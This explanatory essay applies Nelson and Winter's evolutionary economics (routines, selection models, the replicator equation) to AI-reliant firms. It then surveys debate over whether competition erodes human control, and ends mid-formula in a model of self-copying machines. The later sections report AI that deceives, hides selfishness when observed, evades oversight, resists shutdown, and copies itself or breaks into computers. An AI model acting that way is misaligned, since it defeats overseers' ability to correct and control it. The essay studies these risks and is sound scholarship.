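# Nelson and Winter's Evolutionary Economics and Competitive Selection for AI-Reliant Firms

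## What did Nelson and Winter say about how firms change?

Evolutionary economics explains economic change by variety and selection. Firms do the same job in different ways, and the ways that earn more tend to spread. The field took its modern form from *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by the American economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. They treated a firm largely as a set of habits. In their account, firms want profit but do not work out the most profitable course of action. They keep their habits until results disappoint, then look for something better, and they grow or shrink according to how profitable their habits are.

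Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and others have since used similar reasoning to warn that competition will favour AI-reliant firms, which leave a large share of their work and decisions to AI systems, until people lose control. Control here means people's practical ability to understand, correct and reverse what AI systems do in firms and in the wider economy. The warning combines two claims, that markets spread AI-reliant practices and that this spread causes people to lose control. The first could be true even if the second is false, and Nelson and Winter's theory applies much more directly to the first.

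### The question they inherited

Economics textbooks assume that a firm chooses the prices, output and methods that bring it the most profit. By the 1940s, researchers who studied how firms set prices had found nothing resembling that calculation. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian suggested that the discrepancy might not matter much. Nobody can know the best choice in advance under uncertainty, but the firms that happen to make money survive, whatever their reasoning. Milton Friedman used this idea to defend the textbook assumption in 1953, arguing that firms behave "as if" they maximised profit because competition removes those that do not.

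Nelson recounts an obvious reply to this defence in *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism* (2005). If the theory of the firm rests on competition weeding out bad performers, economists should model this process and prove the result instead of asserting it. Winter took up that task in his Yale dissertation, which he finished in 1964. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalled that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had never mentioned. Nelson raised a second difficulty in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change* (1995), a survey of the field. Even where "as if" holds, it explains little about why firms act as they do, and it gives only a start on predicting what they will do once conditions change.

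Nelson and Winter worked together at the RAND Corporation, a California think tank with substantial US Air Force funding, from 1959 to 1961 and again in the late 1960s. Nelson had been studying invention and economic growth. Both thought that standard growth theory gave technical change a central place but did little to explain how it happens. Winter contributed the argument about selection, and in 1967 a chance request to lecture on Joseph Schumpeter, the economist of innovation and "creative destruction", led him to return to Schumpeter's early work.

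The realistic picture of the firm came from Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. They had observed businesses directly and found that firms made everyday choices of price and output through standard procedures and local bargaining. Winter reviewed Cyert and March's 1963 book and saw that it had what his own work lacked, a believable account of the firm. His work had the market that theirs left out, but he had picked the behaviour of the firms in it for mathematical convenience.

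### Routines, and why they last

A routine is a firm's regular way of doing something, such as a production method or a rule for pricing, hiring or investment. At a bank that lends to small businesses, a clerk might check the applicant's accounts, a loan officer compare the repayments with the applicant's income, and a weekly committee review any loan above a certain sum. The staff follow these steps without asking each day whether they are the best way to lend.

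Much of what makes the procedure work isn't written in any manual. An experienced officer notices that a set of accounts looks too smooth but can't fully explain how she noticed. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and Winter says Polanyi was a considerable inspiration for the book's account of skill. Winter also distinguishes the "nominal routine", the procedure as prescribed, from the pattern people actually repeat. A rival who obtained the bank's manual would have only the nominal routine.

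Routines also serve as the firm's memory. The bank retains its knowledge of lending because its staff keep making loans, with each person's step prompting the next. In a 1994 laboratory study of pairs of people, Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan found evidence that groups store routines as procedural memory, the kind that holds skills. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson draws on their work in *The Concept of a Routine* (2004) to explain that this type of knowledge decays slowly but is hard to put into words or carry into a new setting. He retells a story about a time-and-motion expert who watched film of motorised artillery crews from the Second World War and could not see why they paused for three seconds before each shot. An old soldier recognised the pause as a holdover from the days when somebody had to hold the horses.

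Nelson and Winter also gave a political reason why routines persist. In their 1982 book, they described a routine as a truce. The bank's sales staff want to lend more, its risk staff want fewer defaults, and the Thursday committee is where they settled that dispute. A manager who proposes changing the committee's threshold may have a good technical case, but the proposal reopens the dispute, and people who can live with the current terms have reason to leave them alone.

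A routine can outlast both the people who built it and their reasons for building it. Scholars disagree about how rigid this makes firms in practice. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argue that organisations can do little to change their routines, so industries change mostly because some firms fail and others replace them. Hodgson treats the question as open.

### How routines change and spread

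Nelson and Winter said that firms change, but usually under pressure. They took the idea of satisficing from Simon: a firm keeps a routine as long as its results are good enough, and searches for a better one only when they are not. It can search by inventing a routine or by imitation, which means copying one that another firm already uses. For example, if a bank's loan losses stay below the level its directors will tolerate, it keeps lending as before, even if another bank nearby uses a better method. The bank starts searching once losses pass that level.

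In market selection, firms with more profitable routines grow and the others shrink or close. A bank with fewer bad loans has more money to lend. It opens branches that use its lending procedure, and its market share rises. The procedure becomes more common in the industry even if no manager has changed their mind.

Routines carry a firm's character forward, as heredity does for a species. Search produces new variants, as mutation does, and market selection changes how common each variant is. The parallel with biology is only loose, though. Hard times prompt firms to search, but mutation happens regardless. A firm can also copy a useful practice from a competitor, which an animal cannot do with a neighbour's trait, and then pass it on to every branch it opens afterwards. This resembles the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which biologists associate with Lamarck, and the abstract of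 the 1982 book accordingly describes the theory as a combination of Darwinian and Lamarckian views. A practice can therefore spread both through the growth of firms that have it and through imitation by firms that do not, so it could spread across an industry without any firm going bankrupt.

### Is a routine really like a gene?

Nelson and Winter wrote of "routines as genes", and later writers have argued about how seriously to take the phrase. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) defend it most fully, in *The Firm as an Interactor*. They treat routines as replicators and firms as interactors, two terms borrowed from the philosophy of biology. A replicator, such as a gene, is copied and passes on its features. An interactor, such as an organism, carries replicators and deals directly with its environment.

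They use a four-part test from the anthropologist Robert Aunger for the first half of this. The source must help cause the copy, the copy must resemble the source in the relevant respects, the information that makes them similar must come from the source, and there must now be two things where there was one. They argue that routines pass this test because employees take methods with them when they change jobs, consultants carry practices between clients, and a firm that opens a second plant rebuilds its procedures there.

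Their test for an interactor is more formal. Let p(i, j) be the probability that i expires if j expires, and let ε be a small positive number. For a firm w to count as an interactor, four conditions must hold:

- For every routine r in the firm, p(r, w) ≥ 1 − ε. If the firm dies, its routines almost certainly die with it.
- Each routine is part of the firm's structure and meets the outside world through the firm.
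- For every outside replicator or interactor x, both p(x, w) and p(w, x) are below ε. Neither depends on the other to survive.
- The firm's properties determine how many successors its routines can expect in a given environment.

A loan officer's personal skills are not among the firm's replicators, because she keeps them when the bank fails. A team inside the bank usually does not count as an interactor, because it seldom outlives its employer. The firm itself meets all four conditions. Takeovers are harder to classify. Hodgson and Knudsen hold that a firm has not expired when another firm absorbs it, though they add that its routines rarely survive intact.

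Nelson is unpersuaded by much of this vocabulary, and remarks that "replicator" "certainly would not have been my first choice." He distinguishes a broad and a narrow version of "Universal Darwinism", Richard Dawkins's term for the idea that Darwin's principles apply well beyond biology. He is happy with the broad version, in which culture changes through variation and selection but the details may differ greatly from biology. The narrow version involves looking for gene-like units in culture and organism-like carriers to hold them, which he thinks makes for bad social science.

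Nelson mainly objects that the narrow version leaves out purpose. Engineers consider a wide range of designs and build one, so much of the variation occurs in people's heads and much of the selection happens before anything reaches the market. Selection in the market is often purposeful too, because a firm that is doing badly frequently changes its practices and survives. Where competition is weak, managers may choose practices for reasons that have little to do with profit, such as the interests of the most influential group inside the firm. Nelson also writes that many technologies pass from user to user with considerable fidelity, while many elements of business practice are neither consistent nor easy to transfer.

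The two positions are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Nelson accepts a clear analogy between practices and genes for firms in competitive markets. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that routines are far less durable than genes and are copied far less exactly, and they call it an empirical question whether meaningful replication occurs in economies at all. Whether "replicator" is the right word seems less important than two facts that emerge from the argument.

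One is how faithfully firms copy practices. If every bank that imitates a lending procedure ends up with something rather different, one bank's success is a poor guide to the next bank's, and selection has nothing stable to act on. Hodgson and Knudsen warn that too much copying error of this kind stops selection from doing anything useful. Nelson is less worried. He thinks the process can still be evolutionary, only "less crisp".

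The other is how far foresight can steer the process. It is somewhat reassuring that people who choose their practices can choose differently, but foresight is weakest where it would be most useful. An aircraft designer has wind tunnels and prototypes, whereas Nelson observes that managers can learn about a new form of organisation almost only by trying it. Careful thought by each participant also doesn't add up to a plan. Scientists and engineers think hard but choose different approaches, and competition afterwards largely settles who was right. The directors of every bank in a country might understand their own decisions perfectly well and still together create a banking system that none of them would have picked. Foresight can probably do more to shape the criteria of selection. Societies require safety tests before a drug can go on sale, and aeronautical engineers treat safety as a binding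 constraint on design. Both rules change which products can succeed.

### When software carries out the routine

Hodgson notes that Nelson and Winter compared a routine to a computer program, and he criticises them for not clearly separating the program from its output. He argues that a routine is the capacity that produces the behaviour, so it still exists when the office is empty. If the bank gives its loan approvals to an AI system, the routine becomes an actual program. Nelson, Winter, Hodgson and Knudsen built their accounts around human habits and skills, so most of what follows is inference from their work.

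The first change is in how practices are copied. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that habits, unlike DNA or computer viruses, do not copy themselves directly. One person imitates another's action, and a roughly similar habit forms. Copying a program reproduces the instructions themselves. Moving a practice from people to software should therefore shift it from the badly copied side of Nelson's contrast towards the faithfully copied side, and make both imitation and market selection more effective. The shift is only partial, because a second bank can license the same model and still lack the first bank's sense of which data to trust and when to overrule the result.

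Software may also help firms foresee the effects of a change. The bank can test a new model on ten years of old applications before it lends any money, which is an imperfect test but a better one than the Thursday committee had.

The idea of the firm as interactor fits less well. If an outside supplier owns the model, the bank can fail while the model stays in use at a hundred other banks, which makes the first of Hodgson and Knudsen's conditions harder to meet. If the bank can no longer lend without that supplier, the third condition is also harder to meet. Whether the practice survives then depends partly on the supplier's success, and no longer mainly on any one bank's.

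Firms may also find it hard to return to a routine they have abandoned. Hodgson and Knudsen observe that routines decay when people stop using them, because the individual habits that sustain them fade or the people leave. A bank whose officers have not judged an application themselves for five years may no longer have the routine it would need to move the decision from the machine back to them, even if it still employs them.

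## How do their models decide which practices spread?

Nelson and Winter built their account of the firm into computer simulations. *Technical Change in an Evolutionary Model* (Nelson, Winter and Schuette, 1976) presents the first of the two main models, which concerns economic growth. The 1982 book presents it again alongside a model of competition through innovation. Both models follow production techniques, but the reasoning also applies to any pricing or lending rule that affects profit.

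### The growth model

All firms in the growth model make the same product. Three numbers describe each one: its capital K, the labour it needs per unit of output (a_L) and the capital it needs per unit of output (a_K). The last two make up its technique, and the firm can't use more machines and fewer workers without finding a different technique. Silverberg and Verspagen (1995), in *Evolutionary Theorizing on Economic Growth*, describe what happens in each period:

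1. Each firm produces K / a_K units and hires the workers its technique requires. The wage w depends on how much labour all the firms want and how much is available.
2. If a unit of output sells for 1, the firm earns a return on its capital of (1 − w a_L) / a_K.
3. A firm that earns at least 16% keeps its technique. A firm that earns less searches, either for a technique nobody has used yet or for one to copy. Chance decides which kind of search it makes.
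4. A searching firm that finds something adopts it only if it expects a higher return than it earns now. Its estimate may be wrong.
5. The firm pays a dividend out of its profit, and what remains after depreciation becomes new capital. A firm that makes losses shrinks.
6. Would-be firms with no capital search too. If one of them finds a technique that promises more than 16%, it has a 25% chance of entering the market.

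Under the 16% rule, firms satisfice, searching for a new technique only when their return on capital falls below 16%. The growth of some firms prompts others to change, because it pushes up wages and lowers the others' returns. Suppose a firm needs two dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output. If wages take 60 cents of that dollar, the firm earns 40 cents on two dollars, or 20%, and keeps its technique. If more efficient competitors then expand, hire more people and push up wages until they take 70 cents, the firm earns 15% and starts to search, although nothing has changed inside it.

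When a firm searches for a new technique, its chance of finding a particular one falls steadily the more that technique differs from its present one. When a firm imitates others, its chance of finding a technique is proportional to that technique's share of the industry's output. A common technique is therefore easier to copy than a rare one, whether or not it is better.

Nelson and Winter tested their model against US data for 1909 to 1949 that the economist Robert Solow had analysed in 1957. Output per hour of work doubled over those years, and Solow attributed about seven-eighths of the rise to technical change and the rest to greater use of capital. His calculation relied on a production function, a formula that gives the output an economy can get from any combination of labour and capital. In place of this formula, the evolutionary model has individual firms, each with its own techniques.

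Nelson and colleagues fitted the model to Solow's data in what they called a "rough calibration". The book's analysis covers 16 runs, in which four settings varied between high and low: how far firms could search from their current technique, how much they relied on imitation, how much they paid in dividends, and how strongly their search favoured saving labour. The simulated paths of output, capital, labour and wages broadly resembled the historical ones.

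In runs where firms could search further afield, technical change was faster, capital per worker was higher and the industry was less concentrated. More imitation also raised capital per worker and lowered concentration, because firms that copied a leader's technique stopped falling behind. Higher dividends slowed technical change and reduced capital per worker. A bias towards saving labour raised capital per worker.

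The match with Solow's data is, by itself, weak evidence for either Nelson and Winter's model or the standard one. Silverberg and Verspagen point out that a standard production function can fit such totals closely even when the firms behind them behave in ways that contradict it. They also note that the test used a single dataset, from before the productivity slowdown of the 1970s changed what growth models had to explain. Windrum (2004), in *Neo-Schumpeterian Simulation Models*, credits the model with also producing a few large firms among many small ones, with market shares that shifted over time. Solow's model has no individual firms. The safest conclusion is that firms which follow habits and search only under pressure can generate realistic growth, but this doesn't establish that growth in the United States actually happened that way.

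The models make a simplification that affects how fast practices spread. As Silverberg and Verspagen observe, a firm that finds a better technique applies it to all its capital at once and pays only for the search. This assumption would be strange for a steel mill, which has to replace its furnaces. It is a little more realistic for a firm that changes its software, though such a firm still has to reorganise the work around it.

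### Competition through innovation

Joseph Schumpeter had argued that firms compete mainly through new products and methods, and less through small differences in price. In the 1982 book, Nelson and Winter modelled an industry of this kind. A firm's output is its productivity times its capital:

Q = A × K

All firms sell at one market price P, which falls as total output rises. Each firm pays c per unit of capital in production costs, and also spends r_n on innovation and r_m on imitation. Its profit per unit of capital is therefore:

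P × A − c − r_n − r_m

The more a firm spends on research, the better its chances of imitating or innovating. A firm that imitates successfully gets the best technique in use in the industry. One that innovates successfully draws a new productivity level at random, which may be higher or lower than its current one. The firm then keeps the most productive of its old, copied and invented techniques. Profit pays for growth, so productive firms expand, which raises total output and lowers the price. The lower price reduces the profits of firms that haven't improved.

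Industries that began with equal firms tended to become concentrated. Research spending rises with a firm's size, so a large firm has more chances to find a better technique and can apply it to more capital. The advantage from early luck therefore tends to last. Concentration was highest when imitation was hard, when the underlying technology advanced quickly, and when successful firms kept expanding instead of limiting output to support the price.

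In some runs, firms that spent nothing on innovation outgrew the innovators by copying the best technique soon after another firm had paid to discover it. Silverberg and Verspagen describe how Winter extended this idea in a 1984 model that divided firms into mainly innovative and mainly imitative ones. Which kind did better depended on whether new knowledge came from outside the firms, such as from public science, or from their own accumulated experience.

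### The replicator equation

The part of these models in which firms grow at different rates has a simple mathematical core. Suppose that an industry contains several types of firm, that type i holds a share x_i of the capital, and that its capital grows at a rate f_i. The average growth rate, weighted by share, is f̄. Then each share changes according to the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

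A type gains share when it grows faster than average and loses share when it grows more slowly. Because only differences in growth rates matter, a recession that lowers every firm's growth rate by three points does not affect how the shares change.

The biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher introduced equations of this kind in 1930 to describe natural selection, and f_i is what biologists call fitness. If each type's fitness is constant, average fitness changes only because the shares do:

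df̄/dt = Σ f_i x_i (f_i − f̄) = Var(f)

This is Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness across the population, so it rises slowly when firms are nearly alike. A variance can't be negative, so the average never falls, and it stops rising only when the fittest type has displaced the rest. If half of an industry's capital grows at 2% a year and half at 6%, the average growth rate is 4% and the variance is 0.0004, so the average rises by only 0.04 percentage points in a year.

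Applied to markets, the theorem seems to promise that competition will find the best technology and spread it. Windrum recounts how economists soon noticed that the promise depends on constant fitness. In most markets, a firm's success depends on what other firms do. The average then changes for a second reason, which is that the fitness of each type is itself moving:

df̄/dt = Var(f) + Σ x_i (df_i/dt)

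The second term can be negative and large enough to outweigh the first. Suppose banks advertise mainly to take customers from each other. A bank that advertises always earns two percentage points more than one that doesn't, but everyone's return falls as advertising spreads. With no advertising, all banks earn 8%. When nearly all of them advertise, the advertisers earn 5% and the rest earn 3%, so no bank can raise its return by stopping alone. Advertisers grow faster at every stage, so advertising takes over and the average return drops from 8% to 5%.

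When a cheaper technique spreads in Nelson and Winter's second model, total output rises and the price drops, so customers gain while firms may earn no more than before. A fall in average profit is therefore not always a bad sign. The equation tracks the growth of firms, which can move with or against the welfare of everyone else.

If a technology becomes more useful as more firms adopt it, an early lead may decide the outcome, and Windrum cites models in which an inferior technology wins this way. He also cautions that the equation leaves out invention, since it only redistributes shares among existing types, and that real markets are unlikely to work as quickly or efficiently as it implies. Some modellers add a term to slow selection down.

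### When selection misses the profit maximisers

In his dissertation, Winter had used simple models of an industry to expose the unstated assumptions in Friedman's "as if" argument. The growth model shows where such assumptions enter. Firms must use their profits to grow, which won't happen if the owner of the most profitable firm spends the money on a house. Some firms must already be maximising profit, because selection can only favour the best of what is present, and a firm that stops searching at 16% may never discover that 25% was possible. Firms must also behave consistently. If a firm was right last year by accident and does something else this year, its extra capital now supports a different practice. Finally, the advantages of size must not outweigh those of better practices. A mediocre large firm may have lower costs than a better small one.

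Chance creates a deeper difficulty. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled an entrepreneur who raises money from investors for a risky business and promises them dividends from its earnings. They proved that an entrepreneur who maximises the expected sum of discounted dividends is certain to fail eventually. Many other ways of running the business also earn positive expected profits and attract investors, but give it some chance of surviving forever.

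A profit-maximising firm eventually fails because it limits its cash reserve. Discounting makes a dollar paid out today worth more than a dollar paid out later, so once the reserve reaches a certain size, the firm pays out any surplus. A long enough run of losses will eventually empty a reserve limited in this way. An entrepreneur who lets the reserve keep growing makes the firm worth somewhat less to investors, but the reserve may grow faster than losses drain it. If new firms vary enough in their behaviour, nearly all the firms that survive for a long time will be ones that did not maximise profit.

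The theorem concerns survival over an unlimited period, and a firm can do a great deal before it fails. Still, it implies that the most profitable firm need not be the one that lasts, so competition can reward caution, at least about dangers to the firm itself.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates. An industry contains AI-reliant firms alongside human-checked ones, where people still review decisions. AI-reliant firms hold a share x of the industry's capital, and their capital grows faster by g a year. With only two types, the replicator equation becomes:

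dx/dt = g x (1 − x)

The AI-reliant share of capital follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, fastest at one half, and slowly again near the end. The ratio of AI-reliant to human-checked capital grows exponentially at the rate g. When the share rises from 10% to 90%, this ratio rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. This takes a time of ln 81 / g, or about 4.4 / g.

Suppose AI-reliant firms earn four percentage points more on their capital each year and reinvest all of it, so that g is 0.04. Suppose also that human-checked firms can copy the practice and, as in the growth model, are more likely to do so when it is more common. Each year, human-checked capital switches at a rate of 0.5 times x, which is 5% when AI-reliant firms hold a tenth of the industry and 25% when they hold half. This copying adds 0.5 to g.

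| Case | g | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Four-point profit advantage, no copying | 0.04 | about 110 years |
| The same, with slow copying (0.1) | 0.14 | about 31 years |
| The same, with fast copying (0.5) | 0.54 | about 8 years |
| Four-point advantage, six points of expected accident losses, no copying | −0.02 | never; the share shrinks |

A four-point advantage is substantial, but the growth and decline of firms would take more than a century to make the practice dominant. Imitation can do so in eight years. The time depends heavily on the copying rate, as the second row indicates, so forecasts of a practice's spread should probably give more weight to how readily firms copy each other than to how many go bankrupt. Fast copying also makes a practice's eventual share a poor guide to its profitability. In the third row, copying accounts for more than nine-tenths of the speed.

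In the last row, accidents cost AI-reliant firms an average of six points a year, which more than cancels their advantage. Market selection then reduces their share, but slowly, taking about 37 years to cut it from 10% to 5%. Copying could reverse this result, because firms imitate the profits they can see. Suppose the six-point average comes from a one-in-ten chance each year of an accident that destroys 60% of all AI-reliant capital. In a year without an accident, AI-reliant firms look four points better than their rivals. The chance of eight such years in a row is about 43%, and by then fast copying could have spread the practice to most of the industry. Firms that copy whatever has recently earned the most would adopt it, even though calculating the expected loss would have led them to hold back.

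All of this assumes that the AI-reliant firms pay for their own accidents. If customers or the public bear the losses instead, g goes back to 0.04 and the practice spreads as if it were safe. With a four-point advantage and six points of losses, firms would have to bear more than two-thirds of the damage before market selection made the practice less common.

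## Would competition between firms erode human control?

Spreadsheets and barcodes also spread through competition, and nobody lost control of the economy as a result. Anyone who expects a worse outcome from AI-reliant firms has to explain what would be different this time. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the best-known explanation, which breaks down into five steps:

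1. Delegating to AI pays, because AI systems become cheaper, faster and more reliable than people at more and more tasks.
2. Firms that delegate more outcompete the rest, as mills with power looms outcompeted hand weavers, or their rivals copy them.
3. Firms cut oversight. People check the AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction the checks look like a waste of money.
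4. Control becomes hard to regain. AI systems end up running power grids, financial systems and other things that people can't do without, and they start to develop their own successors.
5. The AI agents that spread are selfish. Agents that deceive people, gather power or resist shutdown achieve more, so firms copy them more.

The third step is gradual. A company might give its AI detailed instructions for each advertisement, find after a year that the results are good, and then start asking only for a new campaign. The AI can do such an open-ended task better if it can also spend money, direct other AIs, and hire and fire staff.

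In the fifth step, Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends anything. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. The definition is broad enough to include an AI that does a clerk's job well and leaves the clerk unemployed, so it's easy to show that selfish AI will spread in this weak sense. Showing that deceptive or power-seeking AI will spread is much harder. Here he argues that agents with looser rules have more options, so an agent told never to break the law will sometimes lose to one told not to get caught.

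### Where Nelson and Winter's theory helps

Hendrycks doesn't cite the 1982 book. He cites other works for the idea that Darwinism applies outside biology, including a 1993 book by Hodgson and the 2006 journal version of the essay in which Nelson rejected the narrow form of universal Darwinism. Nelson and Winter's theory nevertheless supports Hendrycks's second step better than any biological analogy does. If delegating is more profitable, market selection and imitation will spread it.

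The theory only partially supports the third step. Checking an AI's work costs money, so a firm that stops checking earns more as long as nothing goes wrong. But a satisficing firm with good returns doesn't look for savings, and its review committee may be part of a truce that nobody wants to disturb. These habits would probably delay the cuts more than prevent them, because as leaner rivals grow, everyone else's returns fall.

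In the fourth step, the decay of unused routines explains why one firm might struggle to take a decision back from its AI, but not why a whole society would. The fifth step needs premises from elsewhere because the competitors are now AI agents, rather than firms as in the first three steps.

### Three conditions, and what they leave open

Hendrycks argues that AI agents would evolve, using three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Agents must differ from each other (variation), later agents must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds of agent must spread faster than others (differential fitness). AI agents seem likely to meet all three, since companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and use the successful ones more widely. Retention doesn't require exact copies, and even a model trained from scratch inherits designs and data from its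 predecessors.

The conditions establish that selection will happen, but they don't determine which traits it will favour. The Price equation, which Hendrycks calls the central equation for the evolution of traits, makes this clear. Let z be a trait, such as an agent's tendency to evade oversight, and let w be the number of copies an agent leaves. With bars for averages, the equation is:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

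The covariance measures the effect of selection, and it is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term covers changes between an agent and its copies, including any that engineers make on purpose.

Suppose half of all agents evade oversight when they can. If each evader leaves 1.1 copies and each of the others leaves 1, the evaders' share rises from 50% to 52.4% in one generation. If firms catch enough evaders to cut their average to 0.9 copies, the share instead falls to 47.4%. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold in both cases, so the argument that competition erodes human control depends on whether the covariance between evasion and number of copies is positive.

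### A version without selfish AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without the fifth step. It argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever sought power.

They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need people to work and pay taxes. If AI does most of the work, that need disappears and people become less able to steer. Workers who are easy to replace can't strike effectively, consumers without wages have less to spend, and a government that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens.

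Several pressures push firms in this direction. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to become uncompetitive. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but they face few equivalent requirements for AI. And a bank that plans to automate its lending in ten years has little reason to train new loan officers now, so by the time the AI arrives, it may have nobody left who could check the AI's decisions.

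Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to stop the erosion of human control because the pressures behind it reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. People might stay comfortable while their share of economic power shrinks, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy.

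This version fits Nelson and Winter's theory better than the selfish-agent version does, because market selection still acts on the practices of firms. Each AI system could do exactly what its owner wants. But this version relies heavily on the claim that institutions look after people because they need them. Rich countries support millions of pensioners who no longer work, which suggests that votes and laws give people some protection even when institutions don't need their work. The comparison is imperfect, since pensioners live in economies that still depend on other people's work.

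### Wolves or dogs?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, because dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill dogs that attack humans or keep those dogs from breeding. In the Price equation, the covariance between aggression and number of offspring is therefore negative.

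Boudry and Friederich consider a species domesticated when people decide which animals breed, and feral when the animals decide for themselves. AI systems are domesticated by this standard, since they don't reproduce on their own and people choose which ones to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. They add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, because people also breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal AI.

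Hendrycks had anticipated much of this in an appendix. He accepts that people do the selecting, but he thinks competition largely determines what they select. A firm that chooses a safer but less capable system loses business to one that doesn't. He also doubts that people can breed out a trait that an agent can hide. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them, so regulators unknowingly selected cars for passing the test rather than for being clean. A capable AI might similarly behave well only when observed.

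Boudry and Friederich reply to this second point that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. This reply works against a purely evolutionary explanation of selfishness. It is less reassuring about human control, because a deceptive tendency could come from training and then survive selection, and they don't address such scenarios.

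They answer the point about competition with historical examples. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers avoid dangerous airlines, regulators investigate accidents, and courts make companies pay. Security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

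These cases show that competition and safety can go together, but that this depends on the kind of failure. A plane crash is obvious, it kills the airline's own customers, and investigators can usually find the cause. If a bank slowly loses the ability to overrule its lending model, there is no single event to investigate, and the people who would suffer most may not be its customers. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and engineers don't fully understand how it works. On the second problem, they note that farmers bred animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

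### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry resumed the argument in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment. This closely matches the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but they are far more worried about the breeder scenario.

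*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release about the paper, attributes this to the traits people select for. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits that don't affect people's ability to control them. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may also be better at deceiving people and escaping control. Selecting for ability could therefore make systems harder to control, even if nobody wants that. The researchers also warn that imperfect control favours systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

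This answers the dog analogy better than the general claim that evolution produces selfishness, and it applies directly to markets. Firms buy capable systems, so if more capable systems tend to be harder to control, ordinary purchasing decisions will reduce control even when no buyer wants a disobedient system. The argument depends on how strong that link is, which an analogy with farm animals can't settle. Developers might be able to make a system more capable and easier to control at the same time.

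In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, later condensed into a PNAS commentary, Boudry points out that AI development today fits the breeder scenario. Developers use cycles of variation and selection to improve prompts and whole models, but people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that breeders of complex AI can judge only its behaviour, and behavioural tests will miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They see this as an ability that would let an ecosystem scenario begin, not as evolution itself, and they invoke the precautionary principle to call for regulation now.

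In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can do harm, and blames it for needless deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power. He also denies that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense, because a cuckoo's genes spread when it fools its host, whereas a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools a user. That seems too strong for a competitive market. If customers renew contracts for systems that only appear to work well, and developers build the next version from the systems that sell best, then fooling users does affect which systems spread.

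By the end of the exchange, both sides support restricting AI reproduction. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and Müller and colleagues want people to keep control of AI reproduction. They still disagree about how close the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point to a practical obstacle: regulators have no agreed way to measure when a system has moved from selection controlled by people, as in breeding, to selection as in an ecosystem.

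### A market in which machines build machines

Most of this debate has relied on verbal arguments and analogies. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who warn of AI catastrophe for a formal model. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) provides one that bears directly on whether markets can contain selfish AI.

Their economy has machines, electricity and a consumption good. A machine that receives e units of electricity produces f(e) units of output, and its software is a single number, h, that determines how this output is divided. The first h units become new machines with the same software, and the rest goes to people as consumption goods. Machines last one period, so the best design has h = 1, which replaces the machine once and leaves all other output for consumption. Profit-maximising firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, so people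 can always unplug it.

Now suppose a copying error creates a few machines with h slightly above 1. Whether they take over depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers can see each machine's software exactly, prices can keep faulty machines rare. If copies of a self-promoting machine sell for nothing, no firm can profit by giving it enough power to make more than one copy. But only some sets of prices do this. If all machines cost the same, firms have no reason to give faulty machines less power, and the faulty design spreads.

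If buyers can't see the software at all, every machine gets the same power, and the design that copies itself most outcompetes the others. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

The surprising result concerns the cases in between. Buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies a machine made, which is the true number plus an error between −a and a. A good machine makes one copy, so its reading never exceeds 1 + a. Only a higher reading proves that something is wrong. Let G be the cumulative distribution of the error, and g its density. A machine that makes h copies escapes detection with probability G(1 + a − h). Even if buyers destroy all the copies whenever they detect a fault, the faulty design grows each generation by a factor of at least:

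h × G(1 + a − h)

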